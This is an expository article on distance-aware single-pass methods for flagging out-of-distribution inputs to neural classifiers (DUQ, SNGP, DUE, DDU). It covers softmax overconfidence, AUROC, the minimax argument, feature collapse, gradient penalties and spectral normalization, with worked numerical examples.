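# Flagging out-of-distribution inputs by distance in feature space: DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU

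## What a classifier does with inputs it was not trained on

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, for example a scanned digit to one of the ten numerals. Most classifiers of images and text are neural networks fitted to a set of labelled examples, the training data. In use, such a network also receives inputs that belong to none of its classes. It still returns one of the classes, often with a stated probability close to 1. Out-of-distribution detection is the field of machine learning that tries to flag these inputs. One family of methods, distance-aware deterministic classifiers, computes how far the input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation, alongside the prediction. These are single-pass methods, meaning they need only one run of a single network with fixed weights. The main ones are DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU.

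### From an input to a probability

A neural classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which contains nearly all the layers, turns the input into a shorter list of numbers, its features. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels goes in as 3,072 numbers; the network that van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, used for such images has 640 features. Every image thus becomes a point in a 640-dimensional feature space. The output layer then computes one score per class, normally a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and a function called the softmax converts the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into probabilities:

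$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_K}}$$

The division makes the probabilities of the known classes sum to one, so no probability is left for "none of these". The largest probability is the classifier's confidence. Another common summary is the softmax entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable.

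A simple example is a classifier with two classes, A and B, and two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The training examples of A cluster around (1, 0) and those of B around (−1, 0). The output layer computes the scores $s_A = h_1$ and $s_B = -h_1$, so the probability of A is $1/(1 + e^{-2h_1})$. The decision boundary, where both classes have probability one half, is the line $h_1 = 0$.

| Features | Position | Scores for A and B | Probability of A |
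|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | on the boundary | 0 and 0 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | centre of class A | 1 and −1 | 0.88 |
| (3, 0) | beyond class A | 3 and −3 | 0.998 |
| (10, 0) | far beyond class A | 10 and −10 | 0.999999998 |
| (1, 50) | far off to the side | 1 and −1 | 0.88 |

The softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, which grows steadily with distance from the boundary. The formula has no term for where the training data ends. The point (10, 0) therefore gets far more confidence than the most typical member of class A, even though there is no training data near it. Moving parallel to the boundary doesn't change the confidence, so (1, 50) gets the same confidence as an ordinary member of class A.

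*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the effect persists in ReLU networks, even though they transform the input in complicated ways before the output layer. A ReLU is a very common component that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built on ReLUs divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. An input that is scaled up far enough enters a region with no outer edge, and from there on the scores behave as in the table. For almost every starting direction, the confidence tends to 1. The proof requires only that no two classes share identical weights in that outer region, a condition that normal training hardly ever violates.

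Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested images experimentally. They scaled up random-noise images until a network that classifies small photographs gave 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then clipped the pixels to the permitted range. The network still gave more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the clipped images. They also proved that a radial basis function network, by contrast, gives every class nearly the same probability far from all of its stored training points, because each score is a sum of terms that shrink with the distance to those points.

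### The two moons picture

Researchers often illustrate the problem with "two moons", an artificial dataset of points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one per class. Each input has only two coordinates, so a plot can show a classifier's confidence across the whole plane. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' plot for an ordinary softmax network, the network is uncertain only in a band along the boundary between the crescents. Its confidence is high everywhere else, including far from both crescents.

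Averaging over several networks does not help here. A deep ensemble averages the softmax outputs of several networks trained separately from different random weights, and its uncertainty is usually measured by the entropy of that average. If one member gives class A a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, the average is 0.5 and the uncertainty is high. This works only where the members disagree. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that on two moons they all draw nearly the same dividing line, so the ensemble is uncertain only along that line. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) note more generally that an ensemble inherits any error its members share. Two moons is an unusually bad case for ensembles, though.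 The members differ more on real photographs, and papers on single-pass methods use deep ensembles as the standard of comparison.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) distinguishes uncertainty based on distance from the decision boundary, which softmax networks and ensembles produce, from uncertainty based on distance from the data. Unfamiliar inputs call for the second kind, which is low on both crescents of training data and rises in every direction away from them. Liu and colleagues call this property distance awareness.

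Straight-line distance works for points in a plane, but pixel-by-pixel distance between photographs means little, so these methods measure distance in feature space instead. This works only if the feature extractor keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. Failure to do so is called feature collapse.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noticed that earlier papers had never defined these terms formally, so they supplied a definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detection. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. In practice, they treat an input as ID if its correct label is one of the classifier's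 classes. For a classifier whose classes are animals and vehicles, an apple is therefore OOD, but a blurry image of a dog is ID. The same applies to text. For a chatbot that answers questions about the weather, Liu and colleagues count sentences on any other subject as OOD.

A handful of image collections supply most of the ID and OOD inputs in this literature:

- MNIST: greyscale handwritten digits, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images.
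- FashionMNIST: greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, in the same format as MNIST.
- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images.
- CIFAR-100: the same number of photographs in a hundred classes, none of them identical to a CIFAR-10 class, although *OODformer* (2021) points to close relatives such as "truck" and "pickup truck".
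- SVHN: house numbers from street-level photographs, with about 26,000 test images of the ten digits.
- ImageNet: photographs from the web, usually in a version with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images.

A typical experiment trains a classifier on one dataset and then adds inputs from another at test time. The added inputs are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training classes and far-OOD if they do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, as near-OOD, and MNIST, SVHN, textures and scenery as far-OOD. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same groups.

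The labels "near" and "far" are less well defined for ImageNet. With a thousand varied classes, it is hard to say which other objects are similar to them, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors performed on each. Near-OOD inputs are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet by definition. Some OOD inputs are even harder to detect than near-OOD ones. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives the example of facial expressions, where the ID and OOD images can show the same face.

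### How well confidence separates the two

Classifiers can be highly confident on images unlike those they were trained on. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to an MNIST classifier and got an average confidence of 91%. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80.0% on SVHN house numbers, even though the CIFAR-10 classes are all animals or vehicles. Recent networks are even more confident on familiar images. In *ADS-C* (2026), the median confidence on CIFAR-10 exceeds 0.99999.

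Still, 80.0% is lower than 94.9%, and a detector can use the difference. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed ranking inputs by confidence and treating the lowest-ranked as suspect. The usual measure of such a ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ID input.

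Suppose five ID images have the uncertainty scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and five OOD images have 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The OOD image at 0.35 scores higher than three of the ID images, the one at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 22 of the 25 possible pairs of one ID and one OOD image, which gives an AUROC of 22/25, or 0.88. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying all ten by a hundred would leave the AUROC at 0.88. The AUROC therefore does not show where to set the threshold for a flag, or how often a flag is right when OOD inputs are rare.

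By this measure softmax confidence is a respectable detector, and a distance-based method has to beat it to be worth using. Hendrycks and Gimpel got 0.95 for CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, and 0.85 for MNIST against letters in printed typefaces. Hein and colleagues' network scored 0.850 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so the house number got the higher confidence in 15 pairs out of 100. The same network scored 0.856 against CIFAR-100, so SVHN, supposedly the far dataset, was no easier for it to detect than CIFAR-100, the near one.

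### Two reasons to be unsure, and calibration

A classifier trained on digits should be uncertain about both a blurred 3 that might be an 8 and a holiday photograph, but for different reasons. The blurred digit is ambiguous, and a thousand more training digits would not change that. This is aleatoric uncertainty. The photograph is unlike anything in the training data, and the uncertainty would fall if similar images were added. This is epistemic uncertainty, the kind an OOD detector needs to measure.

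Softmax entropy is a decent measure of uncertainty for the blurred digit but an erratic one for the photograph. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) compared networks that differed only in their training run and found that the same OOD input could have low entropy in one network and high entropy in another.

The division between the two uncertainties is a modelling convention, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) argue in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the features available to it. In an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a partly covered two-digit number could be 41 or 11. No number of equally covered examples would settle which it is, but removing the cover would.

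Calibration is separate from either. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 predictions made at 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out that a classifier that ignores its input and always reports the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but can be useless. They also found that good calibration on ordinary test images did not guarantee good calibration on distorted ones. For fully OOD inputs, confidence can't be meaningfully compared with accuracy, because none of the classifier's classes is correct.

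### Four ways to measure the distance

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) keeps one centroid per class, the average of that class's feature vectors, and measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest centroid. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty is meant to grow as an input's features get farther from those of the training data. DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) also ends in a Gaussian process but measures distance to a small set of learned reference points that stand in for the training data. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) keeps the ordinary softmax for prediction. After training, it fits a bell-shaped density to each class's features, so its distance to a class accounts for how widely those features vary in each direction.

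## Why one forward pass, and why distance from the training data

Researchers give two reasons for building distance-aware classifiers. The first is that these methods need only one forward pass (a run of the network), while a deep ensemble needs several. The second is a game-theoretic argument that a classifier can limit its worst errors only if its uncertainty depends on distance from the training data. The single pass does save computation once the classifier is in use, though DUQ saves almost none in training. The game-theoretic argument proves less than its wording suggests.

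### What the single pass saves

An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ times the training, $M$ forward passes per input and memory for $M$ sets of weights. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), which covers small embedded devices, lists these requirements but still describes ensembles as the empirical state of the art for large models. A single-pass method uses one network and adds some work to it. The table compares the two, with the size of each ensemble in brackets. An epoch is one round through the training data.

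| Method and task | Measurement | One softmax network | Single-pass method | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | one training epoch | 21 s | 103 s | 105 s (5) |
| DUE, CIFAR-10 | one training epoch | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 47 s | about 5 times softmax (5) |
| SNGP, CIFAR-10 | one image in use | 3.91 ms | 6.25 ms | 38.10 ms (10) |
| SNGP, CIFAR-100 | one image in use | 5.20 ms | 6.94 ms | 42.06 ms (10) |
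| SNGP, chatbot requests | one sentence in use | 10.42 ms | 17.36 ms | 84.46 ms (10) |
| DDU, image segmentation | one prediction in use | 275 ms | 263 ms | 876 ms (3) |

DUQ takes almost as long to train as five ordinary networks because its training loss includes a gradient penalty, which requires the derivative of the output with respect to every input pixel. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured 27 seconds per epoch without the penalty. The derivative isn't needed at test time, when DUQ ran 25% slower than one softmax network and about four times faster than five of them.

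Van Amersfoort and colleagues later reported that DUE, with ten learned reference points, has a runtime 3% higher than a softmax network's. The epoch times they give show a difference of nearly 4%. These are training times, so they don't directly show how fast DUE is in use.

SNGP took between a third and two thirds longer per input than one softmax network, and was five to six times faster than an ensemble of ten. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, the 2020 paper that introduced SNGP, says it maintains the latency of a single network, which understates the added time. Some of that time may be avoidable, because the weights no longer change after training. Spectral normalization, the rescaling of weights that SNGP applies during training, raised the CIFAR-10 time from 3.91 to 5.20 milliseconds even with an ordinary output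 layer.

The DDU figures come from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021), where the task is to assign a class to every pixel. DDU ran slightly faster than softmax, but the difference is probably noise, since DDU does the same work and then evaluates a density. The slowest method was MC dropout, which runs one network several times with different randomly chosen units switched off, and took 1.57 seconds for five passes.

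Memory is less of a problem for single-pass methods, but they can be hard to run on tasks with many classes. SNGP adds a matrix of about a million numbers, and its 2020 version adds one such matrix per class. Liu and colleagues consider the Gaussian process in DUE and the densities in DDU too demanding for a task with as many classes as ImageNet, but Mukhoti and colleagues did test DDU on ImageNet.

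The saving also depends on how large an ensemble one would otherwise use. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, van Amersfoort and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.906 from one softmax network, 0.926 from three, 0.933 from five, 0.941 from ten and 0.942 from fifteen. DUQ reached 0.927, about the same as three networks, so the fair comparison at test time is between 1.25 and 3 times the computation of one softmax network. The ensemble also classified more accurately than DUQ, at 95.2% against 93.2%. Liu and colleagues found that an ensemble of SNGP networks beat a single one on most measures, and they recommend using an ensemble wherever resources permit.

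The saving matters most where a model must answer quickly or handle many inputs. The SNGP papers list object recognition in self-driving cars, prediction of clicks on online advertisements, chatbots that must decide immediately whether a request is within their scope, and models that run on users' devices. A person chatting with a bot would hardly notice 84 milliseconds, but its operator would pay for eight times as much computation on every message.

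### A game against nature

Liu and colleagues use a two-player game to derive the need for distance. The classifier assigns a probability to each class, and nature then picks the true probabilities. For in-domain inputs (their term for ID), nature has no choice, because the training data has shown how the labels are distributed there. For all other inputs, nature may pick any probabilities, since no data constrains them. The classifier's best strategy, called the minimax solution, is the one with the least bad worst outcome.

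The game needs a penalty that is smallest only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The Brier score, a squared error on probabilities, has this property, but calibration error does not, since a useless classifier can have zero calibration error. The part of the Brier score that the classifier can influence is $\sum_k (p_k - p^*_k)^2$, where $p_k$ is the stated and $p^*_k$ the true probability of class $k$.

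Let $q$ be the probability that the input is in-domain and $p^{\text{in}}$ the model's own prediction, which the argument takes as given. If nature picks $r$ for the out-of-domain case, the true probabilities are $q\,p^{\text{in}} + (1-q)\,r$. Any answer the classifier might give has the form $q\,p^{\text{in}} + (1-q)\,u$ for some $u$ that sums to one. The in-domain parts cancel, and the penalty is

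$$(1-q)^2 \sum_k (u_k - r_k)^2.$$

Nature does the most damage by putting all of $r$ on the class with the smallest $u_k$, which makes the sum $1 - 2u_{\min} + \sum_k u_k^2$. With $K$ classes, $u_{\min}$ cannot exceed $1/K$ and $\sum_k u_k^2$ cannot fall below $1/K$. Only the uniform choice, $u_k = 1/K$ for every class, reaches both limits. The optimal prediction is therefore

$$p_k = q\,p^{\text{in}}_k + (1-q)\,\frac{1}{K}.$$

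Suppose there are ten classes, the model gives its top class 0.9, and the input has a 50% chance of being in-domain. The top class then gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. It would keep 0.9 if the input were certainly in-domain and drop to 0.1 if it were certainly out-of-domain. For a certainly out-of-domain input, a classifier that kept the top class at 0.9 and spread the rest evenly could incur a penalty as high as 1.79, compared with 0.9 for the uniform answer.

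Liu and colleagues prove the result for a wider family of penalties, including the logarithmic loss that most classifiers minimize in training. Their proof assumes that the true $q$ is known and that the in-domain and out-of-domain regions don't overlap. But OOD detection is the problem of finding $q$. They say in the 2020 paper that the result is meant to show that an optimal prediction must depend on $q$, not to provide a practical algorithm.

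The step from $q$ to distance is less rigorous. Liu and colleagues call distance awareness a necessary condition for the optimal prediction, but the formula contains a probability, and distance is only one way to estimate it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that anyone with samples of the OOD inputs could train a second classifier to separate them from the ID ones. The case for distance is strongest when no such samples exist, as is usually the case.

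Even a perfect distance would not determine $q$, because $q$ also depends on how common OOD inputs are. In the bacterial DNA data that motivated one of Liu and colleagues' tests, 60–80% of real sequences can come from unknown classes. A sequence at a given distance from the training data is then much more likely to be OOD than if unknown classes were rare.

The assumption that nature is hostile is also stronger than many applications need. Liu and colleagues defend it with the example of a cancer classifier, where the true type may require a completely different treatment from the predicted one. They concede that it is too cautious for a pickup truck shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, since "truck" is a sensible answer. Users also can't tell from a uniform prediction whether an input is unfamiliar or completely ambiguous, because both get the same output.

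### The definition of distance awareness

The 2020 paper calls a classifier distance aware if some summary $u(x)$ of its predictive distribution, such as the entropy or the variance, satisfies

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x)\big), \qquad d(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is a monotonic function and the average runs over training inputs $x'$. The definition has to mean an increasing $v$, since otherwise uncertainty could fall with distance.

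The average squared distance is a poor measure of closeness to the training data. For ordinary straight-line distance, with $\mu$ as the mean of the training inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 = \lVert x - \mu \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\lVert x' - \mu \rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every $x$, so the measure depends only on how far $x$ is from the mean. The mean may lie where there is no data, as in the two moons dataset, where it is in the empty space between the crescents. A classifier that followed the definition exactly would be most certain there, where van Amersfoort and colleagues want it to be uncertain.

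Liu and colleagues dropped the square in the 2022 journal version, so that $d(x)$ is the average distance. This helps only a little. Suppose the training inputs lie on a line, half at −10 and half at 10:

| Position of the input | Average squared distance (2020) | Average distance (2022) | Distance to nearest training input | Gaussian process variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, middle of the gap | 100 | 10 | 10 | almost 1 |
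| 10, on the training data | 200 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 15, outside | 325 | 15 | 5 | almost 1 |

By the 2020 measure, the middle of the gap is closer to the training data than the training inputs themselves are. By the 2022 measure, the two are equally close. If each cluster has some width, the middle of the gap is closer by the 2022 measure too. With inputs spread evenly from 8 to 12 and from −12 to −8, the average distance is 10 in the middle of the gap and 10.5 at the centre of a cluster. A detector needs a distance that can peak in a gap between two clusters, as the distance to the nearest training input can. The average straight-line distance can't, because its value at the midpoint between two points is never more than the mean of its values at those points.

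### Why a Gaussian process behaves as wanted

Both versions of the paper give a Gaussian process with a radial kernel as the classic example of a distance-aware model. A radial kernel is a similarity score that depends only on the distance between two inputs, here $k(x, x') = \exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/2)$. It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls quickly towards 0 as they move apart. The uncertainty of the Gaussian process is its variance,

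$$u(x) = 1 - \mathbf{k}^\top V\, \mathbf{k},$$

where $\mathbf{k}$ lists the similarities between $x$ and each training input, and $V$ is a matrix that the training data determines. Far from every training input, all the similarities are close to 0, nothing is subtracted and the variance approaches 1. Close to even one training input, that input's similarity is large and the variance drops. Distant training inputs contribute almost nothing, whereas they dominate an average distance.

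The last column of the table shows that the variance for a noise-free version of this model is high in the gap, zero on the data and high again outside. No monotonic function can turn the 2020 distances of 100, 200 and 325 into that pattern, so the standard example of a distance-aware model does not meet the definition. The fault is in the definition, since the Gaussian process behaves as intended. Liu and colleagues' plot for one-dimensional data in two clusters shows the same pattern, with low variance near the training points and high variance elsewhere.

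The predicted class scores also return to zero far from the data, so every class gets the same probability, as in the minimax solution.

Whether an input counts as far from the training data depends on the kernel's length scale, the distance over which similarity fades. In the example, the length scale is 1. If the two groups of training inputs lay at −1 and 1, the variance in the middle would be only 0.35, so the gap would count as largely covered by the data on either side.

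### Which distance is meaningful

The argument relies on the assumption that distance between inputs reflects what matters for the task. For sentences, Liu and colleagues have in mind a distance based on meaning rather than on the number of words that differ. Adding "not" changes only one word but reverses the meaning, and a paraphrase can preserve the meaning while changing most of the words.

The training data alone can't determine whether an unusual input should be flagged, as van Amersfoort and colleagues show with a small example. Each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both usually within a few units of zero. The label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional errors, and doesn't depend on $x_2$. A new input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1000$ is certainly unlike the training data, but whether to flag it depends on what $x_2$ measures. If the numbers are medical readings, a doctor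 would want to know. If $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. In either case, training for accuracy doesn't require the network to keep $x_2$ in its features.

The right distance to measure depends on the inputs and the goal. Liu and colleagues recommend distance from the decision boundary when all inputs come from the training distribution and the goal is to find ambiguous ones. They recommend distance from the training data when the input distribution may change and the worst case matters.

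Measuring distance in feature space still requires choosing a distance between inputs. SNGP uses a bi-Lipschitz constraint to limit how much the feature extractor can shrink or stretch the distances between inputs. In practice, the constraint acts on surface distances, such as those between pixels. Liu and colleagues argue that it still preserves distances in meaning, but only loosely, and more loosely the more the two kinds of distance differ.

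## Keeping different inputs apart in feature space

A feature extractor trained for accuracy can discard any information that doesn't help separate the known classes. If it drops $x_2$ in the earlier example, the input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1000$ gets the same features as an ordinary training input with $x_1 = 1$, so no output layer can distinguish the two.

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps OOD inputs onto the features of training inputs. DUQ's loss pulls the features of each training image towards the centroid of its class, but van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't determine where the features of other images go. They suspect that classes with varied images make the problem worse, because the network has to map very different images to the same centroid.

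In the later paper on DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues plot two classes as round clusters of points in a plane, with a grid of unrelated points covering the rest. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane almost onto a single line, and one grid point that had been well away from both classes ended up on top of one of them.

They also show that training a Gaussian process together with its feature extractor directly encourages collapse. Once the model fits the data, the remaining loss is mainly the log determinant of a matrix of similarities between training inputs. For two inputs with similarity $s$, this determinant is $1 - s^2$, ignoring a small noise term. It shrinks towards zero as their features merge, so the network can lower its loss by moving features together.

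### The bi-Lipschitz condition

The usual remedy is to limit how much the feature extractor $h$ may shrink or stretch distances. The feature extractor is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$L_1\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The lower limit prevents collapse by keeping different inputs from sharing the same features. The upper limit keeps the features smooth, so a little noise in the pixels can't move an image far across feature space. An upper limit alone would allow a constant function, which gives every input the same features. With only a lower limit, an ordinary test image could land far from the training images it resembles.

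For detection, the ratio of the two constants matters more than either alone. Suppose a new ID image lies at distance $d$ from its nearest training image, and an OOD image lies at distance $D$ from its own nearest training image. The ID image's features are then at most $L_2 d$ from those of some training image, and the OOD image's features are at least $L_1 D$ from those of every training image. The condition guarantees that the OOD image is farther from the training data in feature space only if $D/d$ exceeds $L_2/L_1$. With constants of 0.5 and 2, $D$ must be more than four times $d$. If $D$ is no larger than $d$, the condition cannot guarantee this order for any choice of constants.

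### The gradient penalty in DUQ

DUQ tries to achieve both limits with an extra term in the training loss. The term uses $K_c$, the similarity between an input's features and the centroid of class $c$:

$$\lambda \left( \Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \Big\rVert^2 - 1 \right)^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \sum_c K_c$ measures how fast the summed similarity changes with the input. The two-sided penalty is zero when this gradient has length 1 and grows when it is longer or shorter. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty's importance relative to the rest of the loss. A one-sided version, $\lambda \max(0, \lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \rVert^2 - 1)$, penalizes only gradients that are too long.

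| Length of the gradient | One-sided penalty | Two-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant function) | 0 | $\lambda$ |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 $\lambda$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 $\lambda$ | 9 $\lambda$ |

A constant function has a gradient of zero everywhere, so the two-sided penalty discourages it but the one-sided penalty does not. On the two moons dataset, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that the one-sided version left regions of high confidence outside the training data.

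The two-sided penalty still doesn't enforce a lower limit. A function that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$ has a gradient of length 1 at every point, so its penalty is zero, but it still collapses the input with $x_2 = 1000$. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, there are 3,071 directions at right angles to the gradient, and a small step in any of them leaves the summed similarity almost unchanged. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that collapse still seems mathematically possible, so they call their explanation speculative and say that more work is needed to explain why the penalty helps.

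Penalizing the gradient of the features themselves would be closer to the stated goal. The DUQ paper also reports trying this, but computing all the derivatives for hundreds of features takes a lot of computation, so it estimates them from random projections. The estimates worked on the two moons dataset but were too noisy on larger datasets.

The penalty also suits residual networks poorly. Their blocks compute $x + g(x)$, the input plus a learned correction. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* points out that holding a block's gradient at 1 can push the correction towards zero, so the block just copies its input. Liu and colleagues add in their 2022 version that the penalty can make deep residual networks unstable to train, and that it over-constrained the network on CIFAR-100. SNGP, DUE and DDU all use spectral normalization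 instead.

### Spectral normalization

A network layer mainly multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. The largest singular value of $W$ is the greatest factor by which it can stretch any vector, and therefore the distance between two inputs. A ReLU after the multiplication can't increase the distance further, so keeping the largest singular value below a bound $c$ limits how much the whole layer can stretch distances.

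Computing the singular values exactly at every training step would take too long. Power iteration estimates the largest one:

1. Start with a random vector $u$ of length 1.
2. Compute $W^\top u$ and rescale it to length 1. Call the result $v$.
3. Compute $Wv$. Its length is the estimate $\hat\lambda$. Rescale $Wv$ to length 1 and use it as the new $u$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Each round multiplies the part of $v$ that lies along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest value soon dominates. For a matrix that stretches the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, with $u$ starting halfway between the two axes, the estimates after one, two and three rounds are 2.864, 2.998 and 3.000. They approach the true value from below, because the matrix cannot stretch a vector of length 1 to more than its largest singular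 value.

If $\hat\lambda$ exceeds $c$, spectral normalization replaces $W$ with $cW/\hat\lambda$. Otherwise it leaves $W$ unchanged. With $c = 0.95$, the normalized matrix in the example would multiply the first coordinate by 0.95 and the second by 0.32. One round per training step is usually enough, because the weights change little between steps and the algorithm starts each round from the previous $u$.

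Spectral normalization alone gives only an upper limit on how much a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. A matrix of zeros satisfies any such limit but maps every input to the same point. The lower limit has to come from the residual connection, which passes $x$ on unchanged.

### The proof for residual blocks

Let $f(x) = x + g(x)$ be a residual block, and suppose that $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $a$, with $a$ below 1. The upper limit follows from adding the two parts:

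$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le \lVert x - x' \rVert + \lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert \le (1 + a)\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

For the lower limit, write $x$ as $f(x) - g(x)$:

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert + \lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert \le \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert + a\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \ge (1-a)\lVert x - x' \rVert$, so the correction can cancel only part of the difference between two inputs. In a stack of $L$ blocks the factors multiply, so the distance between two outputs is between $(1-a)^L$ and $(1+a)^L$ times the distance between the corresponding inputs.

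Neither limit can be improved without further assumptions, since $g(x) = -ax$ reaches the lower one exactly and $g(x) = ax$ the upper one. The same example rules out the higher lower limit of $1/(1+a)$ that appears in an appendix by Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*

The guarantee is very loose for deep networks. The SNGP network for two moons has 12 residual layers, and for that depth the limits are:

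| $a$ | Lower limit | Upper limit | Upper divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 | 531,441 |
| 0.9 | 0.000000000001 | 2,213 | about $2 \times 10^{15}$ |

At $a = 0.5$, the proof guarantees that an OOD input has a larger feature distance than an ordinary test input only if it is more than half a million times as far from the training data. A network can reach this ratio. Suppose every block adds half of $x_1$ to the first coordinate and subtracts half of $x_2$ from the second. After 12 blocks, two training inputs that were 1 apart along $x_1$ are 130 apart, and an input that was 1,000 away along $x_2$ is only 0.24 away. This network satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition even though it almost completely collapses the direction that separates the distant input from the training data.

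### Where practice departs from the proof

The networks that researchers train don't satisfy the assumptions of even this loose guarantee. Smith and colleagues report that work on distance-aware classifiers typically sets the spectral norm bound between 3 and 6. The 2020 SNGP paper used 6 for its image network, and so did Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods. The lower limit $1 - a$ is zero at $a = 1$ and negative above it, so it guarantees nothing at these values. Any bound of 1 or more permits $g(x) = -x$, which makes the block return zero for every input.

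High bounds help preserve accuracy, because a small bound pushes each block towards copying its input and so limits what the network can learn. The 2020 paper recommends trying values such as 0.9, 1 and 2 and keeping the smallest one that preserves the original network's accuracy. Accuracy therefore determines the bound, and the proof has no influence on it once it exceeds 1. By 2022, Liu and colleagues described strict preservation of distance as "both impossible and likely undesirable" and aimed for approximate preservation.

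The bound also isn't always enforced exactly. Most layers in an image network are convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position. For fully connected layers and one-by-one convolutions, the only error in power iteration comes from running a small number of rounds. For larger convolutions, van Amersfoort and colleagues use an approximation that can underestimate how much the layer stretches distances. The weights are then divided by too small a number, and the layer stretches distances more than the bound allows.

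Batch normalization loosens the limit further. It subtracts the average from each channel of the features, divides by the channel's standard deviation and multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$. It can therefore stretch distances by a factor of up to the largest value of $|\gamma|/\sqrt{\text{variance}}$ over all channels. In trained residual networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found values up to about 12, and 95% of the channels had a value above 1. A convolution limited to a factor of 0.95 and followed by such a layer could stretch distances by a factor of more than 11. SNGP normalizes only the convolutions. DUE also rescales the batch normalization layers, which gives the whole network a known upper limit but does not improve the lower one.

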